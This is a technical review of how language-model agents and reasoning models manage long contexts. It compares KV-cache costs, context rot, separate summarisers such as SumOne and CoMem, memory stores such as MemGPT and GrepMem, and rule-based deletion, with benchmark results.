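# Learned context compression in language models, compared with external summarisers, memory stores and orchestration code

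## Why long outputs need context management, and the choices it involves

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. Developers increasingly use these models for long tasks. A model may write a novel's length of reasoning about a single mathematics problem, or it may act as an agent for a hundred turns or more, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line and reading the results. The accumulated text can exceed the amount the model can process at once. Well before that limit, each new step takes more computation as the text grows, and is often less accurate.

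Context management means deciding which text to keep in the model's context, which to delete, and which to replace with something shorter. A program outside the model can do this, or developers can train the model to do it while it generates text. The methods differ in the resources they use, the information they lose, and how much of the retained state a person can read.

### How a model holds its text

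Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a conversion of about 1.33 tokens per English word. The context window is the text a model can attend to at one moment, and it has a fixed upper limit in tokens. Among the models the paper compares, this limit ranges from 200,000 tokens for MiniMax M2.7 to 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol.

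Attention is the operation by which a model draws on earlier text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. In each layer the model computes three lists of numbers for a token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the newest token with the keys of the tokens before it, which gives each of them a score s, and it turns the scores into weights:

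weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights sum to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the context length. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives this as one reason to treat context as a scarce resource.

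The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software that runs the model stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. Its size follows from the model's dimensions:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer, and KV heads are the ones that have their own keys and values. Qwen3-8B, a model with public weights from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, with each number stored in 2 bytes. Each token therefore takes 147,456 bytes (about 147 KB), and a context of 32,000 tokens takes 4.7 GB.

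A measurement in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) agrees with this arithmetic. Verma loaded Qwen3-8B on one H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and let the software use 60% of it. This left room for 221,056 cached tokens. At 147,456 bytes each, they would fill 32.6 GB, close to what remains of the allowance after the model's weights take up about 16 GB. That is enough for only thirteen contexts of 16,000 tokens, so long contexts limit how many users one chip can serve at once. The formula applies to layers with full attention. Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces many of those layers with ones that keep a fixed-size state, had room for 841,632 tokens under the same settings.

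Two processes fill the cache. In prefill, the model reads existing text and computes keys and values for many tokens in parallel. In decoding, it generates new tokens one after another and rereads the stored keys and values for each one, so decoding slows down as the context grows. Belcak and colleagues measured peak decoding speed on rented H100s and converted it into a dollar cost. Serving at a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 multiplied the cost of each generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, by 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and by 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

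In an agent, a program around the model, called the harness, sends it requests, runs its tools and keeps its history. The harness sends the whole conversation again with every request, as Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes for the coding agent Pi. With prefix caching, the provider keeps the KV cache and reuses it for the prompt up to the first change, so the model doesn't have to prefill the same text at every step.

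Cached entries can be reused only up to the point where the new prompt stops matching the old one exactly, because above the first layer a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. Suppose Pi replaces its older history with a summary. The instructions and tool definitions at the top keep their cached entries, but the model has to prefill the summary and the recent messages after it, even though those messages haven't changed. Shortening a history therefore adds computation at first, and saves computation overall only if enough work follows.

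### Context rot

Larger windows and cheaper chips would eventually solve the problems of memory and price, but models also use long contexts badly even when everything fits in the window, a weakness known as context rot.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It compared recall, where the answer appears somewhere in the text, with state tracking, where the model must apply a long series of changes to reach the answer. One state-tracking task is a cup game with 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The model reads a long list of swaps, then answers a question about the balls on one table. Longer inputs contain more swaps, but the amount of state to remember stays the same. From 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall held roughly steady while state tracking declined. The largest drop anywhere in the benchmark, which also covers learning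 patterns from examples, was 80% of a model's own score at 8,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, scored near the maximum on the recall tests but often did no better than random guessing on the cup game.

Some of that fall has other causes. The researchers told the models not to rely on code, which a working agent could have used, and some reasoning models reached their output limit while working through the swaps. More importantly, the number of steps grew along with the number of tokens. Verma kept the number of steps fixed by changing a variable six times, regardless of how much text surrounded the changes. Qwen3-8B solved all 30 trials at 2,000 tokens but only 9 of 30 at 16,000, though it could still retrieve planted strings perfectly at 28,000. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models made no errors at any tested length.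 Added text can therefore make a small model fail at a problem that requires no more steps, while a larger model may be unaffected.

Researchers disagree about which property of the added text lowers accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) attribute the drop to length itself in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put filler between the facts of a problem and the question about it. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce the facts and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they masked the filler from attention, leaving only a gap in the token positions.

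Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that reading of the last test. In Liu's retrieval task, up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler barely reduced the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Hiding the same filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, which suggests that the gap in positions is itself harmful. Visible text in the same format as the sought fact reduced accuracy to between 0.11 and 0.21, and statements giving a different value for the same item were the most harmful. The attention formula may explain why, since a thousand unrelated tokens with low scores add little to the denominator, whereas a few near-copies of the evidence can take most of its weight.

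Liu's retrieval models had at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu does not rule out that length hurts reasoning, so both accounts can be true. The competition account seems more worrying for long outputs, because a model that has worked for hours has usually filled its context with near-copies, such as superseded values, abandoned attempts and older versions of the same file.

A shorter context is not always better. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) argues that agents become less reliable because of the number of dependent steps. If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability of about r to the power H, whatever the context length. When Mittal shortened the context to recent history plus a carried state, success fell faster with the number of steps than it did with the full history.

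Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, got the opposite result from bookkeeping dialogues of 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. With a short statement of the current state, it was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. A solver produced that statement and it was always correct, which no real summariser can guarantee. Both studies used older models, and their tasks differ, but the most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that a short context helps when it contains the right state and hurts when it leaves out something the next step needs.

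### Reasoning traces and agent histories

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 writes traces of up to 96,000 tokens on a single competition problem, which is longer than *The Great Gatsby* at about 64,000. The model writes the whole trace itself, usually in one uninterrupted generation, so the cache grows almost entirely through decoding. If an intermediate result is lost from the trace, the model has to derive it again because there is no other copy.

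An agent's history alternates between the model's own output and the results of its tools. Li and colleagues report an average of 8 million tokens over 154 turns for Qwen3-Coder-Next on a set of software repair problems. That is about 52,000 tokens per turn, so the total probably counts the history again each time the harness sends it to the model. Much of this text comes from a source outside the context, such as a file on disk or a web page, which the agent can open again. But an agent that forgets it sent an email can't recover that fact by sending the email again. The harness regains control at every tool call and can edit an agent's history then, whereas shortening a reasoning trace requires interrupting the generation or changing the cache while it runs.

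Context rot takes partly different forms in agent tasks and self-contained mathematics problems. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on fifteen kinds of office and data task, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the material to search grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 72.0% to 21.3%, and Gemini-3-Flash's fell from 64.0% to 17.3%, although Gemini-3-Flash's context window holds more than a million tokens. One cause was that the amount most agents read stopped increasing once the material passed about 96,000 tokens, which cannot happen in a mathematics problem that has no outside material to search.

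Both search agents and models reasoning at length can give up early. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports search agents that abandoned a question long before their context window was full. On the logic and puzzle tasks in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), models reasoning in one unbroken chain often wrote that they were giving up.

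### The choices

Compaction replaces part of the history with something shorter so that work can continue. Any compaction method must specify what triggers it. In harness-driven compaction, the harness triggers it, usually at a token threshold. This is simple and predictable, but the threshold can fall in the middle of a derivation. In model-driven compaction, the working model chooses when to compact and which part of the history to replace. Li and colleagues combined the two in SelfCompact, where the harness prompts the model at intervals and the model chooses whether to compress then.

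Designers must also choose what produces the shorter version. Program code can apply a fixed rule, such as deleting old tool results. A separate call can produce a summary under its own instructions, possibly with a different model, as Pi does. Or the working model can write the summary while it still has its full context, which lets it reuse the cached prefix.

The form of the compressed context affects computation and readability. People can read plain text, and another model can continue from it. Many methods restart the model in a fresh context that holds only the task and a written summary, and discard the old KV cache. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses in-place masking, which hides a finished stretch of reasoning from later attention but keeps the cache entries of its summary. Other methods use representations that people cannot read. Some use gist tokens,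 special tokens whose cache entries stand for a longer stretch of text, and others replace written reasoning with vectors that the model feeds back to itself.

Another choice is whether to keep the original content recoverable. A system can fetch it again from a memory store or by repeating a tool call, but it can't recover a deleted reasoning trace. The last choice is whether to train the working model to manage context or rely on instructions alone. Training requires data and computing time, and it ties the method to one model.

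Researchers often set a context budget, a token limit far below the model's maximum, to force compression in experiments. A method that outperforms an uncompressed run cut off at that budget may not outperform the same model using its full context window.

The table gives one example of each approach. Kontonis and colleagues include two of them in their survey of earlier work: InftyThink, a restart method (Yan and colleagues, 2025), and gist tokens (Monea and colleagues, 2025).

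| Approach and example | Who decides when | Who writes the short form | Form | Can the model get the original back? | Trained for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate summariser: Pi, by Earendil | Harness, near the window limit | A separate call | Text | By rerunning tools | No |
| Memory store: a notes file, as described by Anthropic | Working model | Working model | Text outside the window | Only what the notes hold | Not required |
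| Orchestration code: tool-result clearing, by Anthropic | Harness | Nobody; code deletes old results | The remaining text | By rerunning tools | No |
| Restart: InftyThink, by Yan and colleagues | Working model, at the end of a chunk | Working model | Text | No | Yes |
| In-place masking: MEMENTO, by Kontonis and colleagues | Working model, at the end of a block | Working model | Text and its cache entries | No | Yes |
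| Hidden states: gist tokens, by Monea and colleagues | Fixed interval | Working model | Cache entries | No | Yes |
| Model-driven compaction: SelfCompact, by Li and colleagues | Working model, when the harness asks | Working model | Text | Only by repeating searches | No |

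## Summaries written by a separate call or a separate model

Most coding agents shorten their history by asking a language model to summarise it when the context window is nearly full. Codex, OpenClaw and DeepSeek Harness send this request separately from the agent's own conversation (Min and Chen, 2026, *Prune the Summary, Not the History*). A different model can write the summary, and several research groups have trained small models solely for this task.

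### Threshold compaction step by step

The coding agent Pi is a useful example because its developers document each step. According to Pi's *Compaction Reference*, compaction starts when

tokens in context > context window − reserve

The reserve is 16,384 tokens by default. With a 200,000-token window, Pi compacts when the total exceeds 183,616 tokens, about 92% of the window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives 90–95% as the usual range for coding agents. Pi checks the total between each round of tool results and the model's response, and again before each new user message. If the provider rejects a request as too long, Pi compacts and retries once.

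Pi then keeps about the last 20,000 tokens of messages word for word, which Earendil puts at roughly 5 to 20 turns. The cut usually falls just before a user message and never separates a tool result from the call that produced it. When a single user request has led to more than 20,000 tokens of work, Pi cuts inside that work and summarises the earlier part of it separately.

Pi converts everything before the cut into a plain transcript that labels the user, the assistant and the tools, because the summarising model might otherwise continue the conversation instead of describing it. Pi leaves out the model's reasoning and shortens every tool result to 2,000 characters, so the summariser never receives most of a long file or test log. Pi prompts the summariser for the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and any data needed to continue. Program code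 adds lists of the files the agent has read and changed, taken from the tool calls.

The next request to the working model contains the usual instructions, the summary and the recent messages. The older messages stay in the session file, but the model no longer receives them. At the next compaction, Pi gives the summariser the previous summary and the newer messages, including those it kept word for word last time. A detail from early in the session therefore keeps reaching the model only if every later summary repeats it.

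The timing of compaction seems to matter little for some models. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens in the coding agent OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. These agents could reread their own files after each compaction, which limits the damage a poor summary can do. Leaving out the reasoning, as Pi does, lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no difference to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

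The summary prompt can also introduce errors. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps, as Pi's does. The summariser then adds plans of its own, and the agent can't tell them from established facts. In one test, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded the task as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In 29 of 35 failed runs with OpenClaw's prompt, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry, and no tool result supported 22 of those entries. Min and Chen added a judge model that deletes unsupported entries after each compaction, which raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

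### Training a model to summarise

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSum*, gave web-search agents a separate summariser. When the history nears the context limit, the harness sends it to the summariser and restarts the agent with only the original question and the summary. The summariser's prompt doesn't ask for plans or missing information, because the researchers worried that listing these would trap the agent in repeated checking.

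Wu and colleagues' results depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the agent WebSailor-30B answered 12.8% correctly without summaries, when its run ended at 32,000 tokens. Summaries from Qwen3-30B let it search for longer, but it scored 12.2%. With summaries from the larger GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 18.8%. They then trained Qwen3-30B on more than 9,000 of GPT-OSS-120B's summaries. With summaries from the resulting model, ReSumTool-30B, the agent scored 16.0%.

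Training the agent to continue from ReSumTool-30B's summaries raised its score from 16.0% to 18.3%, about the same gain as switching to the larger summariser. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, training raised the score from 24.1% to 33.3%, while the larger summariser raised it only to 27.3%. Summaries help less as the context window grows. For another agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, they added 6.8 points at a limit of 32,000 tokens but only 2.3 points at 128,000.

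ReSumTool-30B learned by imitating examples written by a stronger model. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a stronger model by scoring a summary on how well another model can use it to recover the original text. The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 stretches of agent history, split roughly evenly between web search and software work.

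The 2B model first writes a summary of the whole stretch. The training program then divides the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides a random half of them. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, receives the summary, the visible blocks and the recent context, and tries to write out the hidden blocks. Its weights stay frozen, so only the summariser learns. A third model compares each attempt with the original and assigns two scores: recall r, the share of the original content recovered, and precision p, the share of the reconstructed content that the original supports. The reward for a summary S is

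R(S) = average of (rᵢ + pᵢ) over the hidden blocks − λ × |S| / Lₘₐₓ

Here |S| is the length of the summary, Lₘₐₓ is the maximum length, and λ sets the penalty for length. The summariser has no information about which blocks the program will hide, so it has to cover the whole history. Without the penalty, it could get a high reward by copying most of the history. Zhang, Li and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same input and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They compared eight summaries of each history and found that a λ of 0.1 worked best.

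The table shows results for the agent Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which compacted at 32,000 tokens except in the full-history runs. DeepSearchQA tests web research, and SWE-bench Verified tests fixing real software bugs.

| Context given to the agent | DeepSearchQA score | Cost per question | SWE-bench Verified, share solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | $0.170 | 0.63 | $0.286 |
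| Recent messages only | 0.16 | $0.047 | 0.46 | $0.097 |
| Summary by the agent's own model | 0.44 | $0.044 | 0.56 | $0.082 |
| Summary by the untrained 2B model | 0.29 | $0.031 | 0.51 | $0.073 |
| Summary by SumOne | 0.48 | $0.038 | 0.59 | $0.071 |

SumOne recovered about half of the loss caused by the agent summarising its own history, and it cost roughly a quarter as much as keeping the full history. These costs exclude discounts for cached tokens, which would help the full-history runs most, so the real saving is probably smaller.

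SumOne also worked, without retraining, with agents that were not used in its training. GLM-5.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored higher on both benchmarks with SumOne's summaries than with their own. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 74% of the tasks with SumOne, 66% with its own summaries and 78% with the full history. The benefit was less consistent across harnesses. On DeepSearchQA, SumOne scored 0.07 higher than self-written summaries in OpenHands, but only 0.01 higher in DeepSeek Harness and no higher in Codex.

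SumOne lost much more on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of questions about long past conversations. It scored 0.47, compared with 0.77 for the full history. On this benchmark, the model answers from the summary alone and has no files to reopen.

### Summarising while the agent works

Under threshold compaction, the agent waits for the summary. *COMEM* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by running a small memory model in parallel with the agent. In this arrangement, called a k-step-off pipeline, the summary lags k steps behind the agent's work.

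Suppose k is 4. Every fourth step, the harness sends the history so far to the memory model, while the agent continues from its previous summary and the full text of its recent steps. When the new summary is ready, the harness swaps it in at the start of the next cycle. This invalidates the agent's KV cache, so the agent has to prefill the summary and recent steps again. For the next three steps it can reuse the cache and prefill only the new text. Unlike Pi's summariser, the memory model works from the original history each time, so a detail missing from one summary can reappear in the next.

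The shorter context saves time only if faster decoding makes up for the extra prefill:

Y × (L_full − L_short) × b / W > L_short / P

The left side is the time saved while the agent generates Y tokens. L_full and L_short are the lengths of the full and shortened contexts, b is the cache size per token, and W is the speed at which the chip reads its memory. The right side is the time needed to prefill the shortened context at P tokens per second. For Qwen3-32B on one A100, with 1,000 generated tokens, the shortened context must be less than 23% of the full one, so a history of 32,000 tokens would have to shrink to below about 7,400.

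Zhang, Dong and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the memory model and timed batches of 128 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With GLM-4.7 as the agent and k = 4, the time fell from 5,869 to 2,821 seconds (2.08 times as fast), and the share of tasks solved fell from 69.0% to 62.7%. DeepSWE, a smaller agent, ran 1.45 times as fast and solved about as many tasks as before. Values of k from 2 to 8 gave similar results for GLM-4.7. At k = 1, the agent had to prefill its context at every step, and both speed and accuracy fell.

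The speed-up depends on how many agents share the hardware. CoMem ran at 0.86 times the speed of using the full history with 32 tasks at once, and at 2.52 times the speed with 256. When a chip serves few requests, loading the model's weights takes most of the time, so a smaller cache saves little. The method therefore suits a company running many agents more than a developer running one. The researchers estimate that a single server with the 4B model could write summaries for about 300 agents.

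CoMem's summaries contributed less to accuracy than the headline comparison suggests. GLM-4.7 solved 59.4% of tasks with only its recent steps and no summary, and 58.3% with summaries from the untrained 4B model. For another agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max, summaries from the untrained model lowered the result from 46.6% to 42.2%, while summaries from the trained model raised it to 51.0%.

### Predicting what the agent will need

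A separate summariser is practical for the many developers who can reach their agent's model only through a provider's API. They can't retrain the model, but they can change what it reads. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* lists "your own summarizer" as one of three options for developers. A team can also improve the summariser without changing the agent, and the summary stays readable, unlike the encrypted item that OpenAI's compaction service returns.

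The main objection to a separate summariser is that it must choose what to keep without knowing what the agent will need later. Salle and colleagues had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 write summaries for larger agents on PaperBench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same as with its own summaries, but GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.16, to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell by more than half, to 0.18. The test covered only three papers, with two runs each. The researchers suggest that Haiku may suit Opus better because both come from Anthropic. No method they tried, including saving the full history to a file, reliably beat letting the agent write its own summary.

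Haiku had no special training for this job, and the untrained 2B model in the SumOne experiments also did badly. SumOne's success suggests that training matters more than size, although its agents were open-weight or low-priced commercial models, not the top commercial ones. The alternative is to train one model both to act and to summarise, as in *CompactionRL* (2026; see the section on reinforcement learning). According to *SuffiCE* (2026), such methods are hard to get started and generalise poorly. But training the agent can reduce the advantage of a separate summariser. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained agents for each kind of task, the agents' own summaries slightly outperformed SumOne on search (0.57 to 0.55), while SumOne remained ahead on software (0.68 to 0.65).

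The training rewards address the objection in different ways. SumOne's reward encourages the summariser to preserve as much of the history as it can within the length limit, rather than to predict what the agent will need. This explains why the model transfers well between agents. The drawback is that every hidden block counts equally, whether it contains a crucial test result or an irrelevant part of a web page.

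During training, CoMem has a frozen agent choose its next action from the summary and recent steps, and rewards the memory model according to how closely this action matches the one the agent chose with the full history. A memory model trained with one agent can still work with another. GLM-4.7 solved 61.9% of tasks with a memory model trained with Qwen3-Coder-Max, compared with 62.7% with one trained for GLM-4.7. Moving to a new kind of task seems harder. In the SumOne experiments, CoMem nearly matched SumOne on software but scored only 0.32 on web search, well below the agent's own summaries.

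*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) rewards a summary directly for information that will be useful later. A summariser updates a short memory as new text arrives, and a separate frozen model acts on that memory. In the main test, the summariser reads a scientific paper in pieces of 500 tokens and keeps at most 500 tokens of notes. The acting model then answers questions from the final notes alone. With a reward based only on those answers, it is hard to tell which of up to 25 updates lost an important fact, so MaxIM scores every update.

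A scoring model, called the critic, supplies two rewards. The first measures how much the notes z help it predict the target Y, such as the answers to the later questions:

prediction reward = (1 / |Y|) × [log q(Y | z) − log q(Y | no notes)]

Here q is the probability the critic assigns, and |Y| is the number of tokens in the target. Subtracting the second term prevents easy questions from earning a high reward when the notes are useless. Used alone, this reward would encourage the summariser to invent plausible text that happens to fit the answers. The second reward therefore checks the new notes against their sources, the previous notes and the latest text, written here as h:

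grounding reward = (1 / |z|) × [log q(z | h) − log q(z | no source)]

An invented claim gets no reward because the source doesn't make it any more likely. The target answers are needed only during training.

The reading test deducted a third of a point for each wrong answer and allowed the model to decline to answer. MaxIM scored 66.4% with the grounding reward and 51.5% without it, while training on the final answers alone scored 54.4%. In conversations with simulated users, the assistant did slightly better with MaxIM's summaries than with no summary, but slightly worse with summaries trained only on the final result.

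Jeong and colleagues also criticise rewards based on reconstruction, because a false statement added to an accurate summary need not make the original any harder to recover. SumOne's precision score partly addresses this. An invented detail lowers the reward if the reconstructing model copies it into a hidden block, but if the model ignores the detail, the only penalty is for the added length. MaxIM's grounding reward checks the summary itself, which looks like the better safeguard. However, MaxIM's results come from reading and dialogue, and both its summariser and its acting model were Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't show that a much smaller summariser could do the same for a coding or search agent.

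## Memory stores and orchestration code outside the model

Developers can keep old text outside the context window and let the model fetch parts of it later, whereas a summariser must predict what the agent will need. They can also write code that controls what the window contains, by deleting old tool output, giving each subtask its own context, or holding a long document in a variable.

### Paging and linked notes

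*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrowed its solution to limited context windows from operating systems, which move data between memory and disk so that programs can use more data than memory holds. At the time, GPT-4's context window held only 8,192 tokens.

MemGPT divides the context window into fixed instructions, a small notepad that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window, one database holds every message, and another, the archive, holds any text the model saves. When the prompt reaches about 70% of the window, the harness adds a warning so that the model can save important details. When the window is full, the harness removes about half a window's worth of the oldest messages, and a model call merges them into a running summary at the head of the queue. The removed messages stay in the message database.

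The model retrieves text from the archive by calling a search function. The archive indexes each passage by its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, so passages about similar things have similar embeddings. The database compares the query's embedding with those of the stored passages and returns the closest matches one page at a time.

In a test, GPT-4 correctly answered 92.5% of questions about earlier conversations when it could search the stored messages, and 32.1% when it had only a summary of them. Search was less reliable on questions about Wikipedia, because the right article often ranked below the first dozen results and the model often stopped paging before reaching it. MemGPT later became the Letta platform, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes MemOS and MemoryOS as further systems based on the same operating-system analogy.

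Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, put more work into organising the store. Their model is the Zettelkasten, a card index in which each card holds one idea and refers to related cards. For each new interaction, a language model writes keywords, tags and a short description, and the system stores a note with seven parts:

note = {content, time, keywords, tags, description, embedding, links}

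The system computes the embedding e from the content, keywords, tags and description together. It then looks for the most similar existing notes, using the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

similarity(a, b) = (eₐ · e_b) / (|eₐ| × |e_b|)

The language model decides which of these neighbours to link to the new note. It can also rewrite the neighbours' keywords, tags and descriptions to reflect the new information. To answer a question, the system computes the question's embedding and adds the most similar notes, usually ten, to the prompt. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code makes two model calls for every memory it stores and none when it retrieves one. The user therefore pays to organise every note, including those never used to answer a question.

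Xu and colleagues tested A-MEM on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. On questions that combine several sessions, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference, was 45.9 with A-MEM and 18.4 with the whole conversation in its prompt. A-MEM also used about 2,500 tokens per question instead of 16,900. However, on questions that had no answer in the conversation, the model scored 50.0 with A-MEM and 69.2 with the whole conversation. One possible reason is that a similarity search always returns something, which makes the model less likely to respond that the answer is missing.

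### Searching an unedited log

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) describes GrepMem, a system that uses no embeddings, notes or links. Like SUPO, a method that trains summaries with reinforcement learning, GrepMem summarises the history and restarts whenever the context is nearly full. Its harness also copies every message, tool call, tool result and summary into a plain text file.

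After the first restart, the model gets a tool that searches this file with regular expressions, which are patterns that can each match many strings. For example, a pattern can match "born in 19" followed by any two digits. The tool returns matching lines from oldest to newest, ten at a time, each with its neighbouring lines and its place in the history. It can also return only the number of matches.

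Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B separately under each of five strategies, with the same 4,000 practice tasks and a context window of 32,768 tokens. The reward depended only on the final answers, so the model received no separate credit for a good summary or a good search.

The comparison uses three benchmarks. In ContextBench, the model reads between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records in small pieces, then receives 24 questions about them. For the KV part, it must give the exact value stored under a key, and for the Log part, it must find or count log entries. BCP-Multi gives the model three difficult research questions at once. In AMA-Bench, the model answers questions about the recorded work of other agents, provided either as a file that every strategy can search or as a stream that the model reads once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

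| Strategy | When the context fills up | BCP-Multi | AMA-Bench, file | AMA-Bench, stream | ContextBench, KV | ContextBench, Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The run stops | 0.2 | 38.3 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Masking | Placeholders replace old tool results | 34.8 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 20.7 | 6.6 |
| SUPO | Summary and restart | 38.1 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 13.9 | 6.6 |
| MemGPT-style memory | Summary, notepad and searchable messages | 39.9 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
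| GrepMem | Summary, restart and searchable log | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 97.4 | 95.3 |

ContextBench shows most clearly how much accuracy falls when a system discards history it cannot recover. GrepMem answered 95–97% of the questions correctly, while the two strategies that shorten the history and keep no copy reached at most 21%. Better summaries could not have closed this gap, because the stored values end in a hash, a string of arbitrary characters that no summary can shorten, and the longest streams are about thirty times the size of the context window.

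MemGPT-style memory did slightly better than GrepMem on the KV questions, so keeping the original text seems to matter more than how the model searches it. Results on the Log questions did depend on the search tool. The MemGPT version searches for a fixed phrase and returns whole messages, five at a time, which makes it awkward to count entries that meet several conditions. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens as GrepMem on ContextBench.

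The log made little difference on AMA-Bench. In the file version, every strategy could search the source again. In the stream version, GrepMem scored 0.9 points higher than SUPO but used 2.3 times as many tokens. Many questions in that version concern causes and changes of state, which a summary can preserve.

On BCP-Multi, GrepMem scored 8.8 points higher than SUPO, but this result is less certain than the ones on ContextBench. Before training, SUPO scored 45.2 and GrepMem 40.9. SUPO also scored 42.9 at its second-to-last checkpoint, and using that score would have reduced GrepMem's lead to 4 points. The reported confidence intervals account for variation between questions but not between training runs. The evidence for a benefit on open-ended research is therefore modest.

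A text search works only if the model knows what to look for. A KV question supplies the key, which is the exact string to search for. In other tasks, the model has to guess the wording, and a search for "revenue" won't find a line that says "turnover". Embeddings can help with synonyms, but no index helps a model that has no reason to search. If a summary omits an email that the agent has already sent, the agent may send it again without checking the log. GrepMem's summary prompt reduces this risk by asking for the document numbers behind each finding, which the model can later search for.

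### Deleting text by rule

A harness can also shorten the history without calling a model. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that delete or truncate text in a coding agent's context but never rewrite it. When the context reaches a threshold, the code keeps the system prompt, the task description and the most recent turns in full. In the older part, it keeps the first 300 characters of each piece of reasoning and reduces each tool call to a short signature, such as the command and the file name. It keeps tool results of up to 500 characters and deletes longer ones, because the agent can repeat the call.

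The code never compacts a compaction. If Lₜ is the work since the last compaction and Cₜ is its shortened form, then

Cₜ = compact(Lₜ)

next context = task + Cₜ + Lₜ₊₁

The previous block, Cₜ₋₁, disappears completely. Text therefore survives one compaction in shortened form and is lost at the next, unless the agent has mentioned it again. Pi instead passes each old summary on to the next.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a fluent summary looks complete, so the agent doesn't go back to the source, whereas a tool call without its result shows the agent what is missing and how to get it. With Kimi K2.7 on SWE-bench Verified, agents reread files 5.0 more times per task under CliffCompaction than with the full history, but only 2.4 more times with summaries. The agents with summaries may have reread less because the summaries contained what they needed, but they also solved slightly fewer tasks,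 70.3% compared with 71.3%, so the summaries did no better.

The savings were largest on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks at the command line. The table shows results for Kimi K2.6.

| Context limit | CliffCompaction, share solved | Cost per task | Summaries, share solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 61.4% | $0.24 | 58.4% | $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | $0.19 | 55.5% | $0.26 |
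| 8,000 tokens | 50.0% | $0.25 | 43.0% | $0.60 |

With its full context, the same model solved 59.2% at $0.40 per task. The improvement in accuracy is within the variation between runs, but the cost fell by about half. Nearly all the saving comes from reading fewer tokens from the KV cache. For GLM 5.1, reading cached tokens made up 78% of the bill without compaction, and CliffCompaction at 16,000 tokens cut that part from $0.43 to $0.09 per task. The extra prefill and output added only $0.06. At 8,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6's agent compacted so often that the cost rose again.

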